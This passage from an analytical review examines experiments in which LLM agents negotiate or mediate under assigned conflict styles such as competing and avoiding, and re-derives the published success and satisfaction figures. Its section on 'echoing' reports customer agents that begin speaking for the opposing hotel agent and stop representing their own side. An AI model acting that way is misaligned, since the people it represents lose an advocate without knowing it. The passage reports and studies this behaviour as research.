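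Agreement rates never rose above 20%, so even the agreeable buyers usually failed to get a deal. All the rates are multiples of ten, which suggests that each condition had only about ten conversations. If so, the difference between 20% for agreeable buyers and 0% for disagreeable ones is only about two deals. The concession figures are more informative because every conversation contributes to them, whether or not it ended in a deal.

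The agreeableness prompts are fairly close to two of the conflict styles. One describes the agent as kind, cooperative and trusting, much like an accommodating party, and the other as argumentative, suspicious and hostile, which is a rude version of competing. A short instruction to accommodate or compete can therefore probably change how much an agent concedes, as well as its tone. A refund percentage doesn't measure whether a party asks about the other side's needs or dodges the difficult issue, so we learn much less about collaborating and avoiding.

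### Fading and echoing

An agent that adopts a style at first may not keep it. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (*Persistent Personas?*, 2025) gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000, and kept each conversation going for more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life and tastes, and others were made up of ordinary requests, such as for a travel plan or a recipe.

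The models stayed in character less as both kinds of conversation went on, and the decline was greater when they had tasks to do. Their scores on a personality test moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no role. Even the longest conversations fitted comfortably within what each model can read at once, so the instruction was still in the model's input but had less influence.

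In a dispute, as in the task conversations, the party has something to get done. But a dispute stays on one subject, while the requests in those conversations jumped between unrelated topics, so a conflict style might fade more slowly than these characters did. A style also has less time to fade in AgentMediation, which has at most five rounds of bargaining, than in SoCRATES, which allows 100 turns.

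Fading can start early, though. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which Llama 2, a very old model, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. It also cites a finding that instructions to debate made agents' personas less stable, which is a problem for simulating conflict. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), models probably drift because the growing conversation draws their attention away from the original prompt. Training that rewards socially desirable replies may add to the drift. ProMediate and SoCRATES both repeat the style on every turn, but they place it before the transcript, so the transcript may still outweigh it.

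When two agents talk, one can also start to take on the other's role, which is called echoing. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, studied more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between customer and seller agents. In one, a customer agent booking a hotel room began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel agent accepted. The rate of echoing ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the kind of deal, and it typically began after seven or more turns. Customer agents echoed more often than seller agents. Reasoning models averaged 32.8%, only slightly below the 37.7% average for other models.

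The problem would not have shown up in success rates, since 93% of all conversations ended in a completed deal. An LLM judge detected it, and agreed with human reviewers in 91% of the conversations they checked. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. But the published experiments on conflict style use models from the same period, and one of the models that echoed, Claude Sonnet 4, also plays the parties in ProMediate.

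Echoing is worse than giving in too easily, because an echoing agent stops representing its own side. An echoing tenant would start arguing the landlord's case, whereas the farmer in AgentMediation who called 10,000 yuan an absolute limit and then agreed to pay 23,500 was still speaking for himself. If conflict styles spread between agents in a similar way, the effect should be most harmful in the one-party condition, because a lone competing party could copy the style of the default agents around it. In the all-party condition, everyone has the same style, so copying another party would do less harm.

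Better prompts only partly prevent echoing. Shekkizhar and colleagues told customer agents that they represented only the customer and had no responsibility for the hotel's revenue, but some still echoed. Requiring structured replies at selected points worked better and cut the rate of echoing to 9%. ProMediate and SoCRATES make each party write a private thought in a set format before it speaks, which may give some protection, but their published fidelity checks don't track whether a party keeps its style from turn to turn.

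*SPASM* (2026) describes one way to do that. Before each turn, a researcher gives a separate copy of the agent the same prompt and transcript, asks it the same few questions about the persona, and compares the answers with those given at the start. Using a copy keeps the questions from influencing the conversation. This would catch an agent that had lost track of its style, but not one that still described itself as competitive while giving way on every issue. Kabanoff found a similar gap in people, whose questionnaire scores were a poor guide to how others saw them behave. A turn-by-turn record of each party's concessions would be a better test of conflict style, and it would also show whether a style had faded or had only ever affected the agent's tone.

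## What happens when one party, or every party, takes a style?

AgentMediation is the best source on how a style affects an outcome, because it is the only one of the three testbeds with all five styles and a condition where only one party takes a style. Chen and colleagues score only how each mediation ends, and they don't publish a turn-by-turn record of concessions.

### Four scores for one mediation

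The success rate is the share of mediations in which every party accepts the final proposal, so a mediation counts as a failure if even one party is undecided.

Satisfaction comes from a second question. Each party rates its satisfaction as very low, low, medium, high or very high, and these levels are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. If c₁ parties answer very low, c₂ answer low, and so on up to c₅, then

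Satisfaction = 100 × ¼ × Σ cᵢ(i − 1) / Σ cᵢ

Satisfaction is the average number of points as a percentage of the maximum, 4. Suppose ten two-party disputes produce 20 ratings in total, of which four are low (1 point), nine are medium (2 points) and seven are high (3 points). The points add up to 4 × 1 + 9 × 2 + 7 × 3 = 43, the average is 43 / 20 = 2.15, and satisfaction is 100 × 2.15 / 4 = 53.75. If everybody answered medium, satisfaction would be 50.

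An LLM judge gives the other two scores, consensus and litigation risk, on the same five levels after reading the case, the dialogue and the final proposal. Consensus is how far the parties have converged on the main issues. Litigation risk is how likely the dispute is to escalate into a lawsuit, so a lower score is better. The judge's instructions for litigation risk mostly concern tone and progress, such as whether the parties are hostile or the talks have stalled.

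Chen and colleagues call consensus and litigation risk objective because a third party rates them, but that third party is also a language model. Satisfaction is the level an agent picks when prompted to say how it feels about the result.

### The main results

DeepSeek-V3 plays the parties in the main experiment. In each cell below, the first number is for the one-party condition and the second for the all-party condition.

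| Style | Success rate | Satisfaction | Consensus | Litigation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default agents) | 82% | 54.8 | 71.0 | 24.0 |
| Competing | 29% / 11% | 43.2 / 35.0 | 53.3 / 33.0 | 40.5 / 64.0 |
| Collaborating | 93% / 99% | 57.7 / 61.1 | 73.3 / 76.3 | 21.3 / 19.0 |
| Compromising | 95% / 99% | 55.7 / 58.7 | 72.5 / 75.3 | 22.5 / 19.3 |
| Avoiding | 54% / 37% | 49.6 / 44.7 | 64.8 / 60.8 | 26.5 / 25.5 |
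| Accommodating | 88% / 97% | 54.2 / 53.4 | 71.5 / 75.5 | 21.0 / 16.8 |

Competing lowers the success rate by far the most, from 82% to 29% when one party competes and to 11% when every party does. Avoiding lowers it to 54% when one party avoids and to 37% when every party does. The other three styles (collaborating, compromising and accommodating) all raise it.

Differences of a few points don't mean much here. Before rounding, nearly all the consensus scores are multiples of 0.25, which fits about 100 mediations per condition rather than the full 330. The results for one compromising party (95%) and one collaborating party (93%) are therefore effectively tied. The published significance tests compare each style with compromising, not with having no style.

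Default agents in AgentMediation settled most of their disputes, whereas Andric's almost never reached agreement. A success rate of 82% can fall by 82 points but rise by only 18, which partly explains why the harmful styles seem so much more powerful than the helpful ones.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with GLM-4-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

| Style | Success rate | Satisfaction | Consensus | Litigation risk |
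|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default agents) | 71% | 66.9 | 68.0 | 27.0 |
| Competing | 42% / 18% | 58.5 / 53.1 | 56.3 / 46.5 | 45.5 / 66.0 |
| Collaborating | 78% / 82% | 69.3 / 71.2 | 70.5 / 74.3 | 27.3 / 25.8 |
| Compromising | 80% / 87% | 68.7 / 70.0 | 71.5 / 73.8 | 27.5 / 25.8 |
| Avoiding | 69% / 45% | 66.9 / 61.9 | 68.5 / 61.8 | 28.0 / 28.5 |
| Accommodating | 79% / 75% | 68.6 / 68.0 | 70.5 / 73.2 | 26.8 / 25.3 |

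The paper describes the trends as consistent with the first experiment. That is fair for competing, collaborating and compromising, but the results for avoiding and accommodating differ between the models. One avoiding party lowers the success rate by 28 points with DeepSeek-V3 but makes almost no difference with GLM-4-Plus (69% against a default of 71%). When every party accommodates instead of just one, the success rate rises from 88% to 97% with DeepSeek-V3 but falls from 79% to 75% with GLM-4-Plus. That drop could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the extra accommodation helped.

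The GLM agents also accept fewer proposals than the DeepSeek agents but report more satisfaction (66.9 against 54.8 by default). So satisfaction scores are only comparable within the same model.

### Why one competing party does so much damage

Every party has a veto, because success requires all of them to accept. Suppose that Sun and Gong, the parties in the dispute over the Chinese flat, decide independently and that a default agent accepts with probability p. Two default agents both accept with probability p², so a success rate of 82% implies p = √0.82, or about 91%. If Gong takes the competing style and Sun still accepts 91% of the time, a success rate of 29% implies that Gong accepts with probability 0.29 / 0.91, or about 32%.

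Much of the drop therefore comes from the scoring rule. If Chen and colleagues had measured the share of parties who accept, the same behaviour would have scored (91% + 32%) / 2, or about 61%. That is still much worse than 91%, but the drop is smaller than the one they reported.

A flexible party has much less power over the result, since it can give up its own veto but not anyone else's. If Gong accepted every proposal, the success rate would rise only to Sun's 91%. One accommodating party brings it to 88%, and one compromising party brings it to 95%, slightly above that limit. A compromising Gong may also make offers that Sun is more likely to accept, although a gap that small could be chance.

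Because any party can veto a deal, one party that often refuses would lower the success rate about as much in a six-party case as in a two-party case. If the default success rate were the same, each default party in the six-party case would accept about 97% of the time. Replacing one of them with a party that accepts 32% of the time would bring the success rate down to 27%. Satisfaction is an average, so one unhappy party in six would have a much smaller effect on it.

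These figures are only illustrations. Real acceptances are not independent, because the parties react to the same proposal, and a mediator who adjusts it to suit a competing Gong may lose Sun's acceptance. Chen and colleagues would need to publish each party's answer separately to show who is refusing.

An agent can also bargain actively and still refuse to make a deal. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) had a buyer and a seller haggle over consumer products, with 100 runs in each condition. They made both agents disagreeable by describing them as very unkind, very selfish, very cold and so on. With GPT-4o, the agreement rate fell from 37% to 1%, but the disagreeable agents still moved away from their opening offer in 90% of runs, compared with 95% for default agents.

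DeepSeek V3.1, a later version of the model in AgentMediation, also became more rigid. Its disagreeable agents moved from their opening offer in 47% of runs, down from 88%, and never accepted. A competing Gong could make concessions for five rounds and then refuse, or repeat the same demand for five rounds, and either would count as a failure.

Some of the collapse came from the hostile adjectives. Keluskar and colleagues also tried a milder description of the agents as direct, candid and sceptical of consensus. With GPT-4o, the agreement rate was then 16%, compared with 1% under the hostile description, but still less than half the default rate. The milder description leaves out selfishness, so it changes the trait as well as the tone. An instruction to compete might likewise do less harm if it left out dominating others.

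The damage also depends on how default agents behave. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (Eom and Khandwekar, 2026) simulated second-hand sales with Gemini 3.6 Flash on both sides and gave a persona only to the buyer. In English, headstrong buyers, who were instructed to aim for their target price and concede slowly, reached a deal in 34% of negotiations, compared with 25% for buyers with no persona. The default buyers often treated their private target as a hard limit and walked out, so even an instruction to concede slowly may have made buyers more flexible.

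In Korean, default buyers reached a deal 74% of the time and headstrong buyers 60%, so the tougher instruction seems to have lowered the deal rate there. Cooperative buyers reached a deal almost every time in both languages. The study covers only 12 items, and the nine-point advantage of headstrong buyers in English could well be noise. The study is still good evidence that one tough party doesn't always bring the deal rate far below the default.

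### Is the all-party effect group polarization?

Every harmful effect in the DeepSeek-V3 success rates is larger when all parties have the style. Chen and colleagues call this group polarization, the social psychology term for the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after discussing something. They cite the fall in success from 29% to 11% when everyone competes and the rise in consensus from 73.3 to 76.3 when everyone collaborates.

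But the all-party condition also has more styled parties, and two competing parties would do more damage than one even if neither influenced the other. Working out the effect that the extra styled party would have by itself shows whether anything is left for polarization to explain.

A competing party accepts about 32% of the time, so by the same two-party calculation as before, two competing parties would both accept about 10% of the time (0.32 × 0.32). The observed success rate is 11%. One competing party lowers satisfaction by 11.6 points. Because satisfaction is an average over the parties, two should lower it by 23.1 points, to 31.6. The observed score is 35.0.

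| Model and style | Success rate predicted for all parties | Observed | Satisfaction predicted for all parties | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, competing | 10% | 11% | 31.6 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, avoiding | 36% | 37% | 44.5 | 44.7 |
| GLM-4-Plus, competing | 25% | 18% | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| GLM-4-Plus, avoiding | 67% | 45% | 66.9 | 61.9 |

Doubling the effect of one party's style predicts the DeepSeek-V3 results so closely that polarization isn't needed to explain them. This is also true of the helpful styles. For example, doubling the effect of one collaborating party predicts a satisfaction score of 60.7, and the observed score is 61.1. Only the litigation risk scores might reflect escalation between competing parties, since doubling predicts 57 and the judge's ratings averaged 64.

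These predictions assume two parties in every case, but some cases have up to six. With three parties, the calculation predicts a success rate of about 4% when everyone competes, which is lower than the observed 11%. Accounting for larger cases therefore still does not support the polarization reading.

The avoiding style with GLM-4-Plus is a real exception. One avoiding party hardly changes the success rate, but when every party avoids, the rate is 22 points lower than predicted. A plausible explanation is that a default party can keep the talks going by making offers that an avoiding party only has to accept, and nobody makes those offers when everyone avoids. That would be a group effect, but it wouldn't require any party to become more extreme.

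A pilot by Keluskar and colleagues also suggests that a style's effect can depend on which agent has it, as well as on how many do. They put one disagreeable agent into an otherwise default team that had to develop research ideas, and counted the milestones the team reached. With GPT-4o, default teams averaged 10.5 milestones and fully disagreeable teams 3.5. Teams with one disagreeable agent averaged 9.7 if that agent was in the lead position, but 4.2, almost as low as fully disagreeable teams, if it was in the next position. AgentMediation chooses the styled party at random, so its averages would hide any effect of that party's role, such as being the one who sued.

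The term is also an awkward fit for a dispute. Group polarization is about people who already lean the same way, whereas Sun and Gong want opposite things and share only a way of arguing. If two competing parties make each other worse, escalation is a better word. One could test this directly by checking whether a competing Gong accepts less often against a competing Sun than against a default Sun.

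### Does avoiding lower the risk of a lawsuit?

Chen and colleagues write that avoiding "lowers visible risk" while leaving the problem unsolved, but in their results litigation risk is slightly higher when parties avoid. It is 26.5 with one avoiding party and 25.5 when everyone avoids, compared with a default of 24.0. With GLM-4-Plus, it is 28.0 and 28.5, compared with a default of 27.0.

A follow-up experiment on 100 sampled cases found a much clearer increase in litigation risk, which was 41.0 when everyone used the avoiding style, compared with 26.8 for default agents. Chen and colleagues ran the experiment with DeepSeek-V3 to study whether agents should be free to switch style, and it included groups whose style stayed fixed.

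A weaker version of the claim is reasonable. In the main experiment, mediations with one competing party fail 71% of the time and have a risk of 40.5. When every party avoids, mediations fail almost as often (63%), but the risk is only 25.5. Failed talks are apparently calmer between avoiding parties than with a competing party. Some avoiding parties may have answered "undecided", as one would expect from that style, and a dispute left unresolved is different from one that an angry party takes to court. The published results don't separate undecided answers from rejections.

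The low risk scores for avoiding groups are somewhat surprising given the judge's instructions. The instructions list avoidance of substantive issues as a sign of medium risk, which is worth 50 points, but avoiding groups average about 25, or low. The instructions also assign silence, avoidance and sidestepping the key issues to the lowest level of consensus, but avoiding groups average 60.8 on consensus, between medium and high. Either the parties didn't visibly avoid the issues very much, or the judge gave more weight to their polite tone than to the lack of substance.

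In the follow-up, consensus among avoiding parties was only 30.0, half the score from the main experiment, although the success rates were nearly identical (36% and 37%). The ratings are evidently much less stable than the parties' decisions to accept.

### Agreement without satisfaction

When every party accommodates, consensus is 75.5 but satisfaction is only 53.4. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus, in which the parties agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied. This is familiar from human disputes, where a tenant may happily agree to let the landlord keep the deposit and regret it soon afterward.

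The gap between consensus and satisfaction in accommodating groups is weak evidence by itself, because the two are different scales and default agents have a gap too. The gap is 22 points for accommodating groups and 16 for default agents. Most of the six-point difference comes from higher consensus, since satisfaction is only 1.4 points below the default. Chen and colleagues say that GLM-4-Plus reproduces the pattern, but with that model, satisfaction among accommodating parties is 68.0, which is slightly above the default of 66.9 and low only compared with compromising and collaborating.

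The follow-up experiment supports their interpretation much better. With DeepSeek-V3 and a fixed accommodating style, consensus was again 75.5, but satisfaction was 47.2, nearly ten points below the default of 56.8. An average below 50 means that at least some parties rated their satisfaction as low or very low, even though all parties accepted the proposal in 95% of cases.

However, the satisfaction prompt may have helped to produce this result. It describes each level to the agents, and its description of "low" is close to a definition of surface-level consensus. That description covers a party that cooperated mainly to avoid conflict or to spare others embarrassment, and it includes the sentence "I outwardly accepted the result, but feel unsatisfied or regretful inside." An agent told to put others first will have produced a transcript that fits this description well, so it might choose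 "low" even if the terms of the deal are no worse for it than for a default agent.

The best reply is that a questionnaire has to describe a problem to detect it. Agents of every style saw the same five descriptions, and nothing forced the accommodating ones to choose "low". The description of "high" also allows for reasonable concessions, so a party that gave something up could still have chosen it. GLM-4-Plus agents read the same descriptions and reported no less satisfaction than default agents, so the wording doesn't produce the result automatically.

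This reply answers the objection that the prompt builds in the result, but only by relying on a model that didn't show the effect. The drop was clear in one experiment with DeepSeek-V3, very small in another, and absent with GLM-4-Plus. An easy way to check how much the wording matters would be to use a plain scale from very dissatisfied to very satisfied, without the descriptions. A better test would compare the final terms with what each party wanted, but AgentMediation doesn't assign values to the terms.

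It is also unclear what inner dissatisfaction would mean for these agents. The satisfaction prompt, like the prompt for accepting or rejecting the proposal, shows no slot for the style. The rating may therefore come from an agent with no assigned style, which reads its earlier obliging lines and infers how a person who said them would feel. That could still be a good guess about people, but it would not be a feeling that the agent had during the talks and kept to itself.

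### Competing against accommodating

Real disputes often involve people with different styles, such as a landlord who competes and a tenant who accommodates. The five styles can form ten mixed pairs, but Chen and colleagues don't report results for any of them.

If each party's willingness to accept depends only on its own style, the DeepSeek-V3 results imply a success rate of about 31% when a competing party faces an accommodating one, since the accommodating party accepts almost anything and the competing party accepts 32% of the time. But an accommodating Sun could offer a competing Gong enough to satisfy him, and the success rate would then be much higher.

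Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, give a reason to expect the second result. They describe agents by warmth and dominance, which roughly correspond to cooperativeness and assertiveness. Psychological theory predicts that dominance in one person encourages submissiveness in the other, so a dominant party and a submissive one may fit together well. They argue that researchers have had no way to systematically test combinations of the two parties' personas, and propose using AI agents to test every one.

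In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) had already tried something similar with seven personas, including competitive, cooperative and altruistic ones. A seller and a buyer, each with a persona, haggled over a single item for up to ten turns. The item cost the seller 40 units to make and the buyer could pay up to 60, so any price in between benefited both. Six models played 1,737 rounds, or about 35 for each combination of personas if the rounds were spread evenly.

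Competitive agents nearly always reached agreement. Only about 4% of their rounds ended in a draw, which could mean either failed talks or a deal at exactly 50, compared with 8% to 9% for agents without a persona. In AgentMediation, by contrast, the success rate with one competing party was only 29%. Competitive sellers also got higher prices on average than altruistic ones (56 against 44).

The setting probably explains much of the contrast. Jeon and colleagues gave each agent the worst price worth accepting, and even a ruthless seller can see that 45 is better than no sale. Gong has no such limit and can go back to court. But the buyers and sellers in Keluskar and colleagues' experiment also haggled over a price, and the disagreeable ones almost never settled. A simple price negotiation is therefore not enough to make tough agents agree.

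None of these experiments pairs the Thomas-Kilmann styles themselves. SoCRATES could easily be extended to do so, because it already pairs composed parties with volatile ones, and parties from different cultures with each other. Yun and colleagues put those traits in each party's private profile, and they would only need to add a style instruction there to set a competing party against an accommodating one.

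## Does the effect depend on the dispute, or on freedom to switch style?

In the experiments described so far, Chen and colleagues varied how the parties behaved but kept the dispute the same, and no party could switch styles. They also ran experiments that changed the dispute, and others that let the parties switch styles partway through.

### Rewriting a dispute to change its cause

Sun and Gong might disagree because one of them lied, because neither can afford to lose the money, or because the rules are unclear. A legal label such as "housing contract" doesn't show which, so Chen and colleagues drew up a list of 29 causes in five groups. They started from a law firm's list of the main causes of conflict. GPT-4o then labelled 1,080 Chinese court cases, adding new causes where none fitted, and legal experts reviewed the result. GPT-4o found unclear rules in 885 cases and misunderstood information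 in 798, and many cases had several causes.

To test a group of causes, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 pick the cause in that group that best suited a case, then rewrite the case's brief to add that cause or make it more prominent. The second column below gives invented examples of what a rewrite might add to Sun and Gong's brief.

| Cause strengthened | Illustrative addition | Success rate | Satisfaction | Litigation risk |
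|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 82% | 54.8 | 24.0 |
| External factors | "The new policy cancelled hundreds of similar sales." | 68% | 43.6 | 39.8 |
| Legal issues | "The rules don't specify who bears the loss when a transfer is halted." | 61% | 39.2 | 36.0 |
| Information conflict | "Gong thought the contract guaranteed full ownership." | 53% | 37.6 | 45.0 |
| Resource conflict | "Neither family can afford another home in the city." | 47% | 37.2 | 51.0 |
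| Behavioural misconduct | "Sun knew the halt was coming and hid it from Gong." | 36% | 31.2 | 53.0 |

The gap between misconduct (36%) and external factors (68%) is much too large to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues explain it with two theories from social psychology. People who believe someone has deceived them feel anger and contempt, which makes them want to punish that person. A common threat tends to make people see themselves as one group.

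They also cite a third theory, that competition over scarce resources causes hostility, but the evidence for it is weaker. Resource conflicts did only slightly worse than information conflicts (47% against 53%), and the published tests show no significant difference between the two on any score.

Every rewrite lowered the success rate, even when the trouble came from outside. Part of the drop may come simply from adding another complication to the case. The experiment doesn't include a neutral rewrite of the same length, which would show how large that part is. DeepSeek-V3 may also have written harsher additions for some causes than for others. The paper describes changes only to the brief, not to the list of facts that the mediator receives. If the facts stayed the same, the mediator in a misconduct case would have to handle an accusation of lying without evidence about whether it was true.

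With those caveats, the cause of a dispute seems to matter nearly as much as a party's style. The success rate falls to 36% when misconduct causes the dispute, not far above the 29% when one party uses the competing style.

Yun and colleagues also found large differences between disputes in SoCRATES, though they measured how much a mediator helped. On average, eight AI mediators removed 41.3% of the remaining disagreement in transactional disputes but only 16.6% in disputes within an organisation. The researchers ran all 40 disputes with each style, so their data could show whether a style does more damage in some kinds of dispute than in others. However, their main results report style and kind of dispute separately, and with only five disputes of each kind, the estimates would be rough.

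### Cause and style together

The cause of a dispute and the parties' style interact if the effect of one depends on the other. They would interact, for example, if a resource conflict did much more damage between competing parties than between default agents. Chen and colleagues looked for such an interaction in 100 sampled cases with DeepSeek-V3, giving every party the same style. In each cell below, the first number is for the original dispute and the second is for the version with a resource conflict.

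| Style | Success rate | Satisfaction | Consensus | Litigation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default agents) | 92% → 55% | 56.8 → 41.2 | 73.8 → 56.0 | 26.8 → 53.8 |
| Competing | 8% → 1% | 14.9 → 11.1 | 3.0 → 1.5 | 89.5 → 99.5 |
| Collaborating | 98% → 90% | 68.9 → 55.4 | 82.0 → 75.8 | 16.3 → 25.0 |

Mediation between competing parties almost completely failed both with and without a resource conflict, though Chen and colleagues cite its failure with the conflict as evidence of "clear nonlinear interaction effects." The conflict lowered the mediation success rate by 37 points for default agents, but could lower it by at most 8 points for competing parties because their rate was already so low. Measured in percentage points, it did the least harm to competing parties, which is clearly not a sensible reading either.

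Odds, the number of successes per failure, are a better scale for this because they can shrink by the same factor again and again without reaching zero. For default agents, the resource conflict cut the odds from 92/8 = 11.5 to 55/45 = 1.22, or by a factor of about 9.4. If it does the same to competing parties, then

predicted odds = (8/92) ÷ 9.4 ≈ 0.009

which is a success rate of about 0.9%. The observed rate was 1%. The same calculation for collaborating parties predicts 84%, and the observed rate was 90%, a gap that could easily be chance. So the success rates contain no good evidence of an interaction with either style.

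The other scores are better evidence that the effect of collaborating depends on the dispute, since they had more room to change. Among default agents, the resource conflict lowered consensus by 18 points and raised litigation risk by 27. Among collaborating agents, it lowered consensus by only 6 points and raised litigation risk by only 9. But satisfaction fell almost as much among collaborating agents (13.5 points) as among default agents (15.6).

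Collaborating parties apparently kept talking calmly and reached agreement, but the shortage still made them unhappier. This fits Kilmann's view that collaborating works best when there is more than one thing to trade.

Testing whether competing interacts with the cause would require a milder combination, such as one competing party in a dispute with an external cause. The odds calculation on the main results predicts a success rate of about 16% for this combination, which leaves some room for the actual rate to be lower.

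### Letting agents change style

When AgentMediation's reflection module is on, each agent assesses the state of the dialogue, the other side's behaviour and the current topic after every turn, then keeps or changes its style. Chen and colleagues left the module off in the main experiments, partly because they consider people's conflict styles fairly stable, but turned it on for 100 cases with each of two models. All parties in a case started with the same style.

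| Starting style | DeepSeek-V3, fixed | DeepSeek-V3, free to switch | GLM-4-Plus, fixed | GLM-4-Plus, free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 8% | 9% | 18% | 44% |
| Collaborating | 98% | 99% | 82% | 83% |
| Compromising | 99% | 98% | 87% | 88% |
| Avoiding | 36% | 85% | 45% | 64% |
| Accommodating | 95% | 95% | 75% | 88% |

When agents could switch styles, results for avoiding improved a lot with both models. With DeepSeek-V3, satisfaction also rose from 29.5 to 53.1 and consensus from 30.0 to 67.5. The damage from avoiding in the main experiment therefore depends heavily on the rule that agents can't stop avoiding.

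For the competing style, the effect of freedom to switch depended on the model. With GLM-4-Plus, it more than doubled the success rate and reduced litigation risk from 66.0 to 43.8, while with DeepSeek-V3 it made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that switching helps prevent breakdowns caused by rigid confrontation, but only the GLM-4-Plus results support this.

### Useful adaptation or a return to habit?

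Chen and colleagues read the results as adaptation, in which an avoiding Gong notices that the talks are stuck and starts naming prices. But the module also lets the model drop an instruction that conflicts with its default behaviour. A model inclined towards collaborating might choose that style whenever someone asks it to pick one, whatever Sun has just done. Both explanations predict a higher success rate for avoiding, but they predict different responses to exploitation. An agent that adapts might become tougher with someone who exploits it, while one that returns to its default would go back to being cooperative.

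Groups that began with the avoiding style and could switch ended up seven percentage points below default agents with both models (85% against 92%, and 64% against 71%). We would expect a gap of about this size if the parties avoided the issue for a turn or two and then reverted to default behavior.

DeepSeek-V3 also drifts back to its default style without being invited to. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) instructed it and two other models to be sarcastic or cold, then ran each version through the same 100 scripted users for 100 turns. An LLM judge scored every reply on seven-point scales. The study compared each score with that of the same model's unstyled reply at the same point in the script, to distinguish a return to the default from random drift. DeepSeek-V3's average distance from its default shrank from 2.78 points early in the conversation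 to 1.16 late when it was sarcastic, and from 2.71 to 1.96 when it was cold.

*SPASM* suggests a possible mechanism, in which a model playing a client goes back to acting like an assistant and starts proposing solutions because the transcript fills up with assistant-like talk. A party assigned the avoiding style would then no longer be avoiding the conflict. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) found that negotiating models have stable verbal strategies, and classed GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, among others, as balanced types that stress cooperation when they concede.

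A return to habit doesn't easily explain why competing persisted with DeepSeek-V3, though. In the experiment by Reani and colleagues, the model's sarcasm faded more than its coldness, whereas in AgentMediation the harsh style persisted and the withdrawn one didn't. One difference is that the scripted users in the first experiment never reacted to the sarcasm, while a competing Gong faces a Sun who is also competing. Gong may have judged that softening first would be a mistake, which would be a kind of adaptation, or may have copied the transcript's hostile tone.

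The success rate of accommodating groups with GLM-4-Plus rose to 88%, well above the 71% for default agents, so these groups can't simply have reverted to default behavior. They could still have picked collaborating or compromising out of habit, since groups fixed in those styles reached 82% and 87%.

The effect may also have come mostly from reflection rather than switching. The module makes each agent assess the dispute after every turn, and in Andric's simulations, keeping private notes was enough to end most deadlocks. A control module that makes agents reflect but doesn't let them switch styles would test this.

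Chen and colleagues publish the final scores but no record of the style switches. A useful record would contain, for every turn, the style before and after, the stated reason, the other side's previous move and the offer that followed. Getting an agent to state its choice is easy. The prompt in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) has a negotiating agent list five strategies at each turn, justify one based on its opponent's past behaviour, and declare it in a fixed format that a program can read.

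An agent's declared style may not match its behaviour, so a study should also record its moves. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two agents bargain over how to share a road between self-driving and human-driven cars. They labelled each turn by whether the agent raised, held or lowered its bid and by its attitude, such as acknowledging, dismissing or pushing. They then compared each turn with the opponent's previous one. After the opponent pushed, agents lowered their bids more often in talks that ended in agreement and raised them more often in talks that broke down. The agents' private notes and public messages showed the same attitude in only 44.5% of turns, though the bids were often identical, so a log of attitude alone would be misleading.

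Zhou and colleagues found that a push or dismissal was followed by a higher bid at least once in every failed negotiation, but in only 2.7% of successful ones. Part of this difference arises because failed talks always run the full five rounds, which gives them more chances to escalate. Counts of style switches would have the same problem unless the researcher compared talks at the same round.

Such a record could help distinguish adaptation from habit. If agents adapt, the new style should depend on the other side's last move. If they return to habit, most switches should lead to the same style whatever the other side did. A better test would be an experiment that freezes the dialogue just before Gong reconsiders, replaces Sun's last message with a friendlier or more hostile one, and checks whether Gong's choice changes. Another would start Gong as a collaborator against a Sun fixed in the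 competing style. An adaptive Gong should sometimes stop collaborating. The published runs can't show this because all the parties in a case started with the same style, so a collaborator faced only other collaborators and had no reason to change.

### More rounds of bargaining

Chen and colleagues also ran 100 cases with three, five and ten rounds of bargaining. More rounds raised the success rate and consensus slightly, and left satisfaction and litigation risk about the same. Removing the closing stage, in which the mediator writes a final proposal, cut the success rate from 92% to 61%.

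However, they varied the number of rounds only for default agents, who already settled 92% of these cases in five rounds, so extra rounds could add few settlements. Extra rounds might matter more for avoiding parties who can switch styles, since each round gives them another chance to start dealing with the issue. Competing parties with DeepSeek-V3 might just repeat the same demands for longer.

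## Does a style pay for the party that uses it?

A success rate doesn't show how well each party does. When Gong competes over the flat, far fewer talks end in a deal, but Gong might get good enough terms in the remaining deals to make competing worthwhile. AgentMediation can't show whether this happens because Chen and colleagues put no value on the terms of a deal. Several other experiments record what each party earns, but none uses the Thomas-Kilmann styles, so their results apply to the styles only by analogy.

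### Creating value and claiming it

Suppose Sun and Gong must settle two issues, the size of the refund and the date Gong moves out. As before, a full refund is worth 80 points to Gong and another year in the flat is worth 20. Sun's son needs somewhere to live, so getting the flat back at once is worth 70 points to Sun and paying the lowest refund is worth 30. Meeting halfway on an issue gives each side half its points for that issue.

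| Deal | Gong | Sun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the refund, Gong stays six months | 40 + 10 = 50 | 15 + 35 = 50 | 100 |
| Full refund, Gong leaves at once | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Full refund, Gong stays six months | 80 + 10 = 90 | 35 | 125 |

The second deal creates 50 more points of value than the first, because each side gives way on the issue it cares less about. In the third deal, Gong claims 10 more points than in the second, and Sun loses 35.

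A competing Gong would push for the third deal. Whether that pays depends on how often the talks succeed and on Gong's fallback:

average payoff = fallback + success rate × (value of the deal − fallback)

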